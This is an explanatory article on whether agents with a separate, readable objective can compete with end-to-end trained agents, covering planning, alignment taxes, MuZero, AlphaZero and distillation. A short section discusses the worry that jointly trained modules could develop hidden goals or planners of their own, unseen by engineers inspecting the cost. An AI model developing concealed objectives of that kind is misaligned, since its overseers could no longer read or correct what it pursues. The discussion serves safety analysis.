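# Can AI agents with a separate, designed objective compete with agents trained end to end?

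## Where an agent's objective can sit, and what it means to be competitive

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that book flights. Designers can put the goal in a separate component that people can read and change without touching the rest of the system, such as a formula that scores outcomes, a model that grades answers or a program that checks proofs. Such a component is an explicit objective. Designers can instead train the whole system until it behaves well. Its goals then exist only in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and people cannot read the goals directly from those numbers.

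People want a readable objective because it lets them see what a system will pursue before it acts and correct a mistake by editing one part. Both benefits last only if training preserves the separation, so that the part people can read is still the part that steers the system.

An agent with a readable objective also has to compete with rival products. Few customers will choose it if it does the job worse, costs more or arrives a year late. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), places current methods on a spectrum from structured pipelines to fully learned systems. Its examples of machines already at work include a small delivery robot. A robot of this kind makes the design choices concrete.

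### One delivery robot, built four ways

Suppose the robot earns one point for each parcel it delivers and loses 0.02 points for every second it spends within a metre of a person. On a crowded shopping street, it would deliver 12 parcels an hour and spend 200 seconds close to people. In the back lanes, it would deliver 10 and spend 40 seconds. The street scores 12 − 4 = 8 and the lanes score 10 − 0.8 = 9.2, so the lanes are the better choice. If the penalty were 0.005, the street would be better, with 11 points to the lanes' 9.8. The best route therefore depends on the size of the penalty, and the four designs differ in where they store that number.

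Some vocabulary first, which Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out formally. A policy is the function that maps a situation to an action. A reward is the number the agent receives for taking action a in situation s, written R(s, a); for the robot, it is the points gained or lost in each moment. The value function is the total reward the agent can expect from a situation onward if it follows its policy:

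V(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. A world model is a learned predictor of what happens after an action, such as where the pedestrians will be in two seconds if the robot turns left. Search means trying out candidate actions in the world model and comparing their scores before moving.

Value differs from reward because it accounts for later steps as well as the next one. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate this with a trip from a to h on a map of eight places, with a toll on each road. From a, the road to b costs 5 and the road to d costs 8, so an agent that considers only the next toll goes to b. But the cheapest way on to h costs 17 from b and 10 from d, so the whole trip costs 22 through b and 18 through d. Control engineers minimise cost where others maximise reward, and they call their version of the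 value function, here the lowest remaining toll to h, the cost-to-go. An agent that already has the cost-to-go can find the best route by looking one step ahead. Without it, the agent has to search. Searching three steps ahead finds a route that costs 19, and it takes five steps to find the one that costs 18. Working out the cost-to-go in advance is an example of amortisation, which means doing the optimisation once so that each later decision takes little computation.

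The discount factor is also part of the objective, though it is easy to overlook. Designers often multiply rewards by this factor for each step of delay, so that later rewards count less. Murphy's overview gives the example of a factor of 0.95 and a decision every tenth of a second, which amounts to a horizon of about two seconds. A delivery robot with that setting would hardly count a parcel due at the far end of the street, even if delivering it earned many points.

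The planning robot's score is a run-time objective, which means the robot uses it each time it makes a decision. Several times a second, the robot generates candidate movements, runs each through its world model, adds up the predicted points, takes the first step of the best candidate and starts again. Engineers call this loop model predictive control. Anyone with access to the code can read the score, and a change from 0.02 to 0.005 takes effect at the next decision. But the loop can take a lot of computation. According to *LeFlow* (2026), a paper on planning with learned world models, one common search method queries the model thousands of times at every replanning step.

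Editing the score is easy, but editing it well may not be. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) left a world model unchanged and replaced only the objective that the planner minimised, which raised success at reaching goals 100 steps away from 26% to 98%. On a second, less accurate world model, the same replacement reached only 34%, while a much cruder objective reached 70%. So a new objective can greatly improve a planner without any retraining of its model, but the best objective depends on how good the model is. Some planners also add a learned value estimate at the end of each plan. If engineers fitted that estimate to the old score, it will keep scoring the rest of the hour at 0.02 until they refit it.

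The reward-trained robot uses the same score, but only as a training-time objective. Engineers let it practise, mostly in simulation, count the points after each attempt and adjust the policy's weights so that the actions that led to more points become more likely. The deployed robot no longer uses the score, and its policy goes from camera image to wheel movement in one pass through a network. The Dreamer family of agents also works this way. According to *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), they use a world model to train a policy but do not plan with it when they act. LeCun (2022), a computer scientist who then led AI research at Meta, draws the same distinction between "Mode-1", in which a policy reacts at once to what the system perceives, and "Mode-2", in which the system plans actions to minimise a cost.

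Engineers can still read the reward-trained robot's score in the training code, but it only shows what the robot received points for, and the robot may have learned something else. If people in the simulator always stood near shop doors, a policy that avoids doors would have earned the same points as one that avoids people, and nobody would find out until the robot met a crowd at a bus stop. To change 0.02 to 0.005, the engineers have to edit the score and train again.

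The checked robot keeps the trained policy and adds a checker, a component that accepts or rejects each proposed action but does not search for a better one. Its rule might reject any movement that would bring the robot within half a metre of a person at more than walking pace, and stop the robot instead. A regulator could read this rule, and an engineer could tighten it quickly. The goal of delivering parcels and the robot's behaviour beyond half a metre remain in the weights. Editing the rule cannot make the robot prefer the back lanes; at most, the checker would reject so many movements on the shopping street that the robot stands still there. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, gives a related reason for adding an independent component: people find it hard to understand how a network that goes straight from pixels to steering makes its decisions.

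For the copying robot, nobody writes a score for parcels or people. Human operators drive it by remote control for thousands of hours, and engineers train the policy to make the movement that the operator made in the same situation. The training signal is the mismatch between the two movements, so it measures only resemblance. The trade-off between parcels and closeness to people came from the operators' habits, and they may never have put it into words or agreed on it. People would have to infer it from what the robot does, and changing it would mean collecting new demonstrations and training again. Copied policies are fast because they need only a single pass through the network, but *LePlanner* (2026) notes that they degrade on tasks with a lot of physical contact, where the demonstrations are a poor guide.

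An end-to-end agent here means one that maps input to action through trained weights and uses no separate objective at run time. The copying robot is end-to-end, and so is the reward-trained robot, even though people carefully designed its score.

### Modules and end-to-end training

The phrase "end to end" is also confusing. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a comparison of self-driving designs, describes an end-to-end system as a single learned module that replaces several connected ones. This description combines a choice of structure with a choice of training. The system may be one network, or it may consist of parts with defined jobs, such as perception, prediction and steering. Engineers may train each part on its own target, for instance by teaching the perception part with labelled pictures of pedestrians, or they may adjust all the parts together using one final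 signal, such as the points earned. Only the joint adjustment should be called end-to-end training, and a system trained this way can still consist of modules.

Many systems combine separate modules with end-to-end training. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) surveys driving systems with names such as "modular end-to-end planning", and Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes components that train on one shared signal but also produce readable lists of objects and road features. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists six separate modules in LeCun's proposed architecture, one of which holds the cost, and assumes that each is differentiable, so a training signal can pass back from one module to those before it.

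Neither choice determines where the objective sits. A robot made of five modules may have no score in any of them, and a planner with a written score may have had all its other parts trained jointly. But joint training can change what the written score means. If engineers train the planning robot's world model only on parcels delivered, training will reinforce errors that lead to more deliveries, so the world model may come to predict that pedestrians always step aside. The planner would then calculate that the robot will spend little time near people and pick the shopping street. The penalty would still be 0.02, but it would no longer steer the robot away from people.

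The post *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* raises a worry of this kind about LeCun's design. If engineers train the modules end to end, the world model, or the module that sets the weights on the different costs, might learn policies of its own that someone inspecting the cost would miss. The post leaves the question open and gives no example of this happening. One commenter argued that if a system already plans, training has little reason to grow a second planner inside a module. Another answered that every module does its own job better by optimising something, so the pressure remains. How much the pressure matters probably depends on the training signal, since a world model that learns only to predict has much less incentive to skew its predictions to suit the planner than one that learns from deliveries.

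### Taxes and kinds of competitiveness

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which Jan Leike wrote while leading OpenAI's safety team, describes three extra burdens of aligning an AI system, or getting it to pursue what people intend. A performance tax is the ability the system loses compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback that alignment takes. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. His example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that the company trained on human preferences. His rough guess is that InstructGPT's development cost 5–20% of what GPT-3's did, and he estimates that the first pass through the process took nine months and later ones about three.

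The performance tax can be negative. On average, human raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. That gain came from a training-time objective. However, the first InstructGPT also got worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI had to mix ordinary pretraining data back in to recover most of the loss.

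*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares a system with whatever its competitors have built, whereas Leike compares it with an unaligned model. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, cost-competitive to the extent that it costs no more to build and operate, and date-competitive to the extent that its makers can have it ready as soon. For example, the planning robot could have no alignment tax relative to the same planner without a closeness penalty and still lose to a rival's reward-trained robot.

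Kokotajlo also points out that what it takes to win varies between contests. If one AI project could gain a decisive lead by setting off a very rapid rise in its system's abilities, a rival system twice as capable at half the price would lose if it arrived 100 days later. In an economy that changes gradually over decades, cost and performance would decide nearly everything, and the arrival date would hardly matter.

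Performance and cost can often be traded for each other, since money buys performance. In the discussion under *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested combining them into a single measure, "competitive with X% overhead". Kokotajlo replied that X would vary widely with the situation. He supposed that doubling quality might be worth as much as cutting the price to a quarter in a gradually changing economy, but as much as cutting it to a hundredth in a strategic struggle between powerful factions.

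Leike defines the conversion exactly. If an aligned model's performance has dropped from Z to Z′, and it needs T% more compute at run time to get back to Z, its tax is T%. The usual way to use the extra compute in a language model is best-of-n, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one that a reward model, a function that scores answers, rates highest. A model that always needs best-of-2 uses twice the compute, so its tax is 100%.

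Leike's second example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks. He calculates the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%, but, as a reader pointed out, that includes the one answer the model would have generated anyway. A tenth of the tasks take 4 units of compute and the rest take 1, so the average is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, and the tax is 30%. In general, when a share p of tasks needs best-of-n, the tax is p × (n − 1). The formula leaves out the compute used to run the reward model, which is small only if the reward model is much smaller than the model that writes the answers.

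The same calculation applies to the robot. Suppose the planning robot delivers 9 parcels an hour, a reward-trained rival delivers 10, and doubling the number of candidate movements closes the gap. The tax is 100% measured in planning compute, but if computing makes up 5% of the cost of a delivery, the delivery becomes 5% more expensive for the customer. This distinction matters because Leike suggests that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, and he means a 10% difference in price.

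The conversion also has a limit. *Alignment tax*, a reference page on the subject, calls the worst case "Max Tax", in which aligning a system destroys all of its performance and no amount of spending restores it. More computing can also fail to help in less extreme cases. A robot that has a tenth of a second to react to a child cannot use a full second of computing to make a better decision, and searching through more possible futures will not correct a planner whose world model is wrong about children.

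## Planning with a learned model against acting from a trained policy

The planning robot and the reward-trained robot can learn from the same records of what a robot saw, what it did and which points it received. Engineers can train a policy directly on those records, which is called model-free reinforcement learning, or train a world model first, which is called model-based reinforcement learning. The robot can then search the world model before every move, or engineers can use the model only to train a policy. The case for a run-time objective therefore depends partly on how much that search improves the robot's decisions.

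### How a planner picks its next move

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes a planner that controls simulated robots using five learned parts. An encoder turns each observation into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state after an action, a reward predictor estimates the reward for that action, and a value function estimates the reward still to come after it. A small policy suggests promising actions. Training adjusts the first four parts together on recorded experience.

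At each decision, the planner looks for the sequence of H actions with the highest predicted score:

maximise over a₀, …, a_{H−1}: E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^{H−1}R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) + γ^H V(s_H)]

Here H is the horizon, the number of steps the planner simulates, and γ is the discount factor. Basic model predictive control (MPC) uses only the reward terms. The last term adds the estimated value of the state where the plan ends.

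The planner cannot try every sequence, so it draws many at random around a first guess and adds some from the small policy. It runs them all through the dynamics model and scores each with the formula. It then moves its guess towards the sequences that scored well and draws again. After a fixed number of rounds, the robot takes the first action and replans, starting from the old plan shifted forward by one step.

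Suppose the delivery robot simulates the next five seconds and compares three plans. Pushing through a group of people keeps it close to them for all five seconds, which carries a penalty of 0.10 points, and ends in a position worth 4.00. Going round them and waiting carry no penalty, and end in positions worth 3.95 and 3.80. Leaving discounting aside, going round wins with 3.95, against 3.90 for pushing through and 3.80 for waiting. Without the value of the final position, going round and waiting would tie at zero, because no delivery happens within the five seconds, and the robot might never set off.

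### The same reward at different times

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) distinguish decision-time planning, in which an agent uses its model to choose the next action, from background planning, which uses the model to improve a policy. TD-MPC2 plans at decision time, while Dreamer plans in the background. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), Dreamer's world model learns to predict the next latent state and the reward. The model then generates imagined sequences starting from situations the agent has actually encountered, and the policy and value function learn entirely from those sequences. Dreamer's reward predictor scores only these sequences, so it is a training-time objective, whereas the reward predictor in TD-MPC2 is a run-time objective.

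MuZero, DeepMind's system for playing Go, chess and Atari video games, uses both a learned model for planning and a trained policy. Before each move, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and mostly explores branches that look good or to which the policy gives high probability. MuZero chooses its move according to how often the search visited each option. During training, the policy learns to imitate the search by matching these visit counts.

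According to *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023), MuZero's world model learns to predict only rewards, values and the policy's choices, not the next image or board position, and all the parts train together end to end. So MuZero is trained end to end, but it also has a separate reward predictor that its search uses on every move.

### Comparisons with model-free agents

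The argument for a world model is clearest on sample efficiency, meaning how much experience an agent needs. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory for problems small enough to list every state and action in a table. For these problems, model-based algorithms reach the best possible sample efficiency even when data are very scarce, though they use more memory and computation. Standard versions of Q-learning, a model-free method that estimates the value of each action directly, are less sample-efficient in some cases. Researchers do not know whether a model-free method could reach the optimum in every case while using less memory. A robot with a camera has far too many possible states for such a table, so the theory is at most suggestive for it.

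Experiments with neural networks gave similar results. Hansen and colleagues compared TD-MPC2 with DreamerV3 and with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard model-free method, on 104 simulated control tasks, using the same TD-MPC2 settings throughout. TD-MPC2 learned from less experience and reached higher final scores. The other two methods tended to become numerically unstable on tasks that involved controlling a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions. However, TD-MPC2's developers ran the comparison themselves, with three training runs per task. TD-MPC2 also differs from Soft Actor-Critic in how it learns to represent a situation, so its lead does not isolate the benefit of planning at run time.

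Dreamer performs well without that planning. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that its third version did well on over 150 tasks with the same settings. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, which requires a long chain of steps. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2025.

Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested a third combination. Their agent, MR.Q, uses the training targets of model-based methods, which give the network more to learn from than the reward alone, but it neither plans nor practises on simulated sequences. With a single group of settings, it was competitive with both specialised and general-purpose methods across several standard benchmarks. It also used fewer parameters than general-purpose model-based agents and was substantially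 faster to train and run. If a model-free agent can keep up by learning from these targets, some of the advantage that people credit to planning probably comes from the targets instead.

Planners therefore seem to be more sample-efficient than model-free agents, though the two are close in final performance. Model-free agents use less compute, and the total difference grows with every decision a deployed robot makes.

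### What run-time search adds

Comparing whole systems cannot show how much search contributes, so Hamrick and colleagues switched off parts of MuZero. They used eight tasks, including two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small 9×9 board and three simulated control problems. They scaled every score so that 0% matches an untrained network and 100% matches full MuZero.

A version that looked only one step ahead during training, and acted without search, reached a median of 46.7%. Deeper search during training helped in two ways. The median was 68.5% when search was used only to produce better targets for the policy, and 66.7% when it was used only to choose actions, which gave the agent better experience to learn from. Using search for both raised the median to 90.3%. All of these versions acted from the policy alone after training. Letting the trained agent search as well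 added another 9.7 points, for a median of 100%.

That last step is the only one that keeps the run-time objective in use, and most of its benefit came from two tasks: 9×9 Go and Acrobot, in which an agent swings a two-jointed pendulum upright. The researchers suggested that for many standard tasks it may make sense to skip search after training. Planning with the learned model also gave only very slight gains on new mazes in a small version of Pac-Man. Even with a perfect simulator in place of the model, scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the new mazes.

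The gains may have been small because the policy had already learned nearly everything the search could find, an explanation He and colleagues mention. If so, search should help more when the policy is poor. He and colleagues did find that MuZero played substantially better with search than with its policy alone throughout training, on two small control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. Part of that gain may have come from the value function, which the search also uses.

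*MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea more directly, using frozen policies that had learned from fixed datasets. The tasks involved teams, such as soldiers in simulated StarCraft battles or several controllers that each moved some of the joints of one robot. At each step, the frozen policy proposed eight action sequences for the whole team, and a separately trained world model predicted the team's reward for each over up to eight steps. The team then took the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, a form of best-of-n selection.

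Planning beat the same policy acting directly in 26 of 30 settings, with an average relative gain of 22.0%. Because the planner had eight candidates and the direct policy had one, the researchers added a control that chose at random among eight, and planning beat it in 23 settings. If the eight draws are independent, as the paper's description implies, a random choice among them is no better on average than a single draw. The control and the direct policy should then perform alike, so the difference between 26 and 23 roughly indicates the noise in a comparison with five random seeds.

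The gains fit the explanation. They were largest where the direct policy had plenty of room to improve and the world model ranked candidates reliably, and close to zero where the policy already scored near the maximum. In eight of the nine tasks, planning helped more as the training data got worse. A delivery robot that learned from clumsy operators would have more to gain from planning than one that learned from millions of well-scored practice runs.

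To achieve this gain, the planner took 474 milliseconds per decision on one type of graphics processor, roughly eight times as long as the direct policy. Scoring with the world model took only 12 milliseconds. The rest went on generating the eight candidates one after another, at about 58 milliseconds each. Two decisions a second is slow for a robot on a crowded pavement. In separate tests, generating the candidates in parallel made that stage 4.2 to 6 times faster. With the same speed-up here, a decision would take about 90 to 120 milliseconds, though the hardware would still do as much computation as eight runs of the policy.

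### How a planner exploits its model's mistakes

A planner chooses the action sequence with the highest predicted score. A sequence can score highly because it is good or because the model overestimates it. The search does not distinguish between these cases, so the more sequences it compares, the more likely it is that the chosen one ranked first because of an error. Researchers say that the planner exploits the model, though the effect requires no intention and results from taking a maximum over noisy estimates.

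Suppose a delivery robot would earn 9 points on any of 1,000 routes, and its model's predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest predicted score will be about 10.6, or about 9.8 if there are only ten routes, but the robot will earn 9 either way. If one safe route would actually earn 9.4, a planner comparing all 1,000 will probably fail to choose it because prediction errors will make other routes look better.

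Real errors are worse than in this example, because they cluster where the model has seen little data. He et al. found that MuZero's model predicted the reward from an action sequence less accurately when the agent's own policy was less likely to produce that sequence. When they ran the search without the policy's guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in two of three environments. With the policy's guidance, the search stayed among familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. This guidance also limits the planner, because a search that stays close to the policy can improve on it only a little. Zou et al.'s planner has the same limit, because it can choose only among sequences that the policy proposed.

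More search can hurt performance. When Hamrick and colleagues raised MuZero's search to 625 simulations per move, the median score fell 4.7 points below the score with the normal number. They also tried breadth-first search, which explores every action evenly, and performance collapsed even when the search used a perfect simulator. Errors in the dynamics model therefore could not be the cause. The value function was wrong about actions that the policy seldom took, and breadth-first search was sure to reach them.

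Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that generate their own intermediate goals. Most accepted goals they could never reach and acted erratically while pursuing them. Adding a learned component that rejected unreachable goals improved several kinds of planning agent.

Training a model to be more accurate on average does not necessarily improve planning, because a planner only needs to rank the candidates correctly. The shopping street is really worth 8 points to the robot and the back lanes 9.2. A model that overrates both by 3 points predicts 11 and 12.2, and the robot still takes the lanes. Another model is exactly right about the lanes but wrongly predicts that pedestrians will step aside, so it overrates the street by 2 points and predicts 10. The robot then takes the crowded street, even though the second model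 has a smaller average error.

In *Learning from World Feedback*, a single-author workshop paper, Wang (2026) found in simulation that more accurate world models did not always lead to better planning. A robot crossed an arena with 12 obstacles, four of them moving, which it could sense only with lidar, a laser range finder. Wang gave the same planner four world models. Three were single models, and the fourth averaged three networks. The largest prediction error among the single models was twice the smallest, but the planner's rewards with them were the same to within one point in a formal equivalence test. The averaged model predicted better than one of the single models but led to worse planning, with collisions in 38% of runs compared with 14%.

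In a second task, a pendulum with damping that the agent could not observe, one model had 8.15 times the prediction error of the other, but the difference between their average rewards (−187.4 and −189.7) was not statistically significant (p = 0.42). Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than the equivalence test in the first task. Wang limits the claim to settings where the agent cannot observe everything relevant, and expects more accurate models to plan better when the agent can and the physics is smooth.

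Another common remedy is to subtract points wherever the model is uncertain. In Wang's arena, this raised collisions from 26% to 34%. The model was uncertain where it lacked data or the lidar picture was ambiguous, which had little to do with where the obstacles were, so the penalty pushed the robot towards predictable but sometimes dangerous places. When Wang instead based the penalty on the shortest lidar distance along the planned path, collisions fell to 1%. Basing it on a small network trained on past collisions cut them to 14%. Neither change required retraining the world model. The lidar result is partly built in, because a collision is a distance of zero. But engineers can use such a direct measurement only if the planner has a score to add it to.

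### Why a learned reward can be hard to read

Wang's planner uses a written score that adds distance to the goal, a small penalty for effort and a weighted risk term. An engineer can read it because the world model predicts positions, which have an agreed meaning. TD-MPC2 also has a separate reward module, but that module is a network that turns a latent state and an action into a number. Nothing in it corresponds to the delivery robot's 0.02 penalty. The penalty's influence would be spread across thousands of weights and mixed with that of whatever else predicted points in the training data.

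The engineer could still test the module by feeding it recorded scenes with a person half a metre away and checking whether the predicted reward drops. But the planner also uses the module to score latent states that the dynamics model predicts, and TD-MPC2 has no decoder to turn those states back into pictures. If a predicted future had a suspiciously high reward, she would have no direct way to see what it contained.

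DreamerV3 does train a decoder, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). Hansen and colleagues left one out because predicting raw observations over long periods is difficult and does not necessarily improve control. In Hamrick and colleagues' tests, however, training MuZero to reconstruct its observations made its model slightly more accurate without changing the overall pattern of results. Making a model readable in this way may therefore sacrifice little performance, at least in simple games. A decoder would show the engineer what the imagined scene looks like, but not which features of the scene earned the points.

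The final value is a further obstacle, because it can outweigh the reward predictor. One of the planners in Wang's robustness tests, modelled on the original TD-MPC, simulates five steps and uses a discount factor of 0.99. If an agent earned the same reward at every step, the five simulated steps would supply about 5% of the plan's score, since 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05, and the value function would supply the rest. An engineer who understood the reward predictor perfectly would still be unable to explain most of that score.

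## Training a policy to copy a search

The planner that Zou and colleagues tested took about half a second per decision, mostly to generate candidates to compare. Engineers can move such work into training by running the search in millions of practice situations, recording its choices, and training a policy to make the same choices in a single pass. Training one system to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation. The distilled policy gets some of the benefit of search with a fraction of the computation per decision, but it no longer uses the objective that guided the search.

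Board games offer the clearest measurements of this exchange because the same network can play with and without search. Researchers compare players on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts the chance of winning. A player 200 points ahead should win about 75% of the time.

### The loop in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program for the board game Go, learned by copying its own search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the method in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program's network takes a position and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of the result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

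Before each practice move, the program ran a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is its number of visits, so it favours promising moves that the search has hardly explored. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. The search's final recommendation, π, is the share of visits each move received.

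Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives a typical case. The network prefers a move that wins a pawn, the search finds that the opponent then has a dangerous reply, and most of the visits go to a safer move. Training pushes the network towards that verdict by minimising a loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, +1 or −1, and θ is the network's weights. The first term is large when the network predicted the result badly, and the second when its move probabilities differ from the search's. The third keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games. Suppose the network gave the pawn capture 60%, the safer move 25% and everything else 15%, while the search gave them 15%, 70% and 15%. The second term is then 1.33, and it would fall to 0.82 if the network matched the search.

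The improved network guides the next round of searches to better moves, which become its next targets. The search therefore improves as the network does, while a human teacher would not. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves more accurately than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero.

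### How much search still adds

If the copy were perfect, the finished program could drop the search and play just as well. Silver and colleagues tested this with AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training and 29 million practice games. With search and five seconds per move, the program had a rating of 5,185. Its network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. Still, distillation had produced a network that, with a single pass per move, came close to the 3,144 rating of AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015 using search spread over 176 graphics processors.

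Braun measured the effect of search in chess in more detail. He trained a fairly small network, with 6.32 million weights, on eight graphics processors for two and a half days. He then played it, using different amounts of search, against Stockfish 13, an older version of a leading chess engine.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
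| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Half of the total gain came from the first hundred searches. Braun estimates that even 100,000 took less than five seconds.

Without search, much larger networks play better. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained a network with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish 16's evaluations of about 15 billion possible moves in positions from human games. The network scores every legal move once and plays the best. In a tournament among programs it reached a rating of 2,299, against 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that supplied the evaluations, so it should score about 9% of the points against that version. The network also had trouble finishing won games. When it rated several moves as certain to win, it could switch between plans without completing any, so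 the researchers had Stockfish choose the move in such cases.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 191 million weights trained to copy the search of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. The network reached a rating of 2,374 with a single pass, using about 1/56 of the computation that the network of Ruoss and colleagues needs for a move. Scoring every legal move raised its rating to 2,466. Ruoss and colleagues had rated an older Leela network at 2,858 with 400 simulations per move, so the best searchless network is probably still a few hundred points behind an older one with a modest search. The comparison is rough because the ratings come from two separate tournaments, which Monroe and colleagues put on one scale by fixing the rating of a single network.

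Monroe and colleagues also combined their network with Leela's search. The full engine was more than 100 points stronger than with Leela's earlier network, and Leela then won several tournaments that included Stockfish. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), one widely used list rated Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444 in April 2026, and both engines search. A better copy of the search has therefore also made the searching player stronger, and has not made search redundant.

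### Why the copy falls short

In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) examined the network of Monroe and colleagues to explain its performance. The network found a forced checkmate 99.9% of the time when the mate was one move away, 77% at four moves and 58% at five. Forcing mate requires an answer to every reply, and the network has to judge all of those replies in one pass.

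They also describe two mismatches. The move chosen by the search may suit only a player who can keep searching, such as a sacrifice that works if every later move is exact. The practice games also came from a player that searched, so a weaker player without search reaches positions that rarely appeared in those games. To correct both mismatches, Miłosz and colleagues had the network play itself without search and rewarded it for results. Their best version gained about 17 points, with an uncertainty of 8, though they warn that picking the best of many versions exaggerates the gain. A version trained only on chess puzzles solved more of them, 96.8% against 93.9%, but lost about 258 points in games.

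In 71% of the puzzles that the network failed, the winning move was its second choice, so even a small search that compared its top two moves would have included the right one. This fits the large gain that Braun found from the first hundred searches.

### The exchange rate between training and running

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search more training can replace. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of the board. On a 9×9 board, an agent trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much compute at run time to play equally well. This held until the search had shrunk to a single position.

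This surprised Jones, who had expected gaining strength to take much less compute at run time than in training. His explanation is that a search at run time has to solve only the current position, whereas training has to improve play over every position that might come up. Training is therefore much harder, but its result can be used in every later game.

The rate shows when copying pays. Suppose an agent costs C to train and c for each decision, so that N decisions cost C + Nc in total. An equally strong agent with ten times the training costs 10C + Nc/15. The totals are equal when

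N = 9C ÷ (14c/15) ≈ 9.6 × C/c

so the heavier training pays once the original agent's running costs would exceed 9.6 times its training cost.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reports that one of Jones's smaller networks uses about 4.12 million arithmetic operations per position searched, or 264 million for the usual search of 64 positions. If training took 10¹⁶ operations, a tenth of the limit Jones set for this board, the formula gives a break-even point of about 365 million moves, or roughly nine million full-length games. The true number could be higher, because a network that small might stop improving before it had used ten times the training. Removing the search altogether, by cutting 64 positions to one, would take about 34 times the training at the same rate, and the break-even point would then be about 34 × C/c.

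Suppose that training the delivery robot's policy takes as much compute as 1 billion planned decisions. A robot that makes five decisions a second for ten hours a day makes 180,000 a day, so one robot would need about 15 years to save as much compute as the extra training used. A fleet of a thousand would need less than a week. A large fleet therefore has good reason to use this kind of copying, and Waymo copies large teacher models into smaller student models for its cars.

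The arrangement that uses the least total compute still includes some search. If run-time compute is inversely proportional to training compute raised to the power 1.18, as Jones's rate implies, the total is smallest when about 54% goes to training and 46% to running. If the number of decisions then rises a hundredfold, the total is smallest with about eight times as much training and a twelfth as much search per decision. The agent would still use its explicit objective, but with less computation per decision as the number of decisions grew.

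These figures come from one small game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that ratings also rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, which supports the training side of Jones's result. Braun's chess network gained 469 points from one tenfold increase in search and 137 from a later one, so the rate probably changes with the amount of search already in use. Snell and colleagues (2024) claim in their paper's title that, for language models, scaling run-time compute well "can be more effective than scaling model parameters".

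### Copying a language model's best answer

Best-of-n is also a simple search, and a model can be trained to copy it. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemma language models so that a single answer would resemble the best of n sampled answers.

If ties are negligible, the best-of-n target makes an answer that outscores a fraction F of the model's other answers n × Fⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, because the answer is chosen only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower. With n = 4, a median answer becomes half as likely (4 × 0.5³), and the very best answers become almost four times as likely. The formula uses only the ranking of the answers, so the size of the gaps between their reward-model scores makes no difference.

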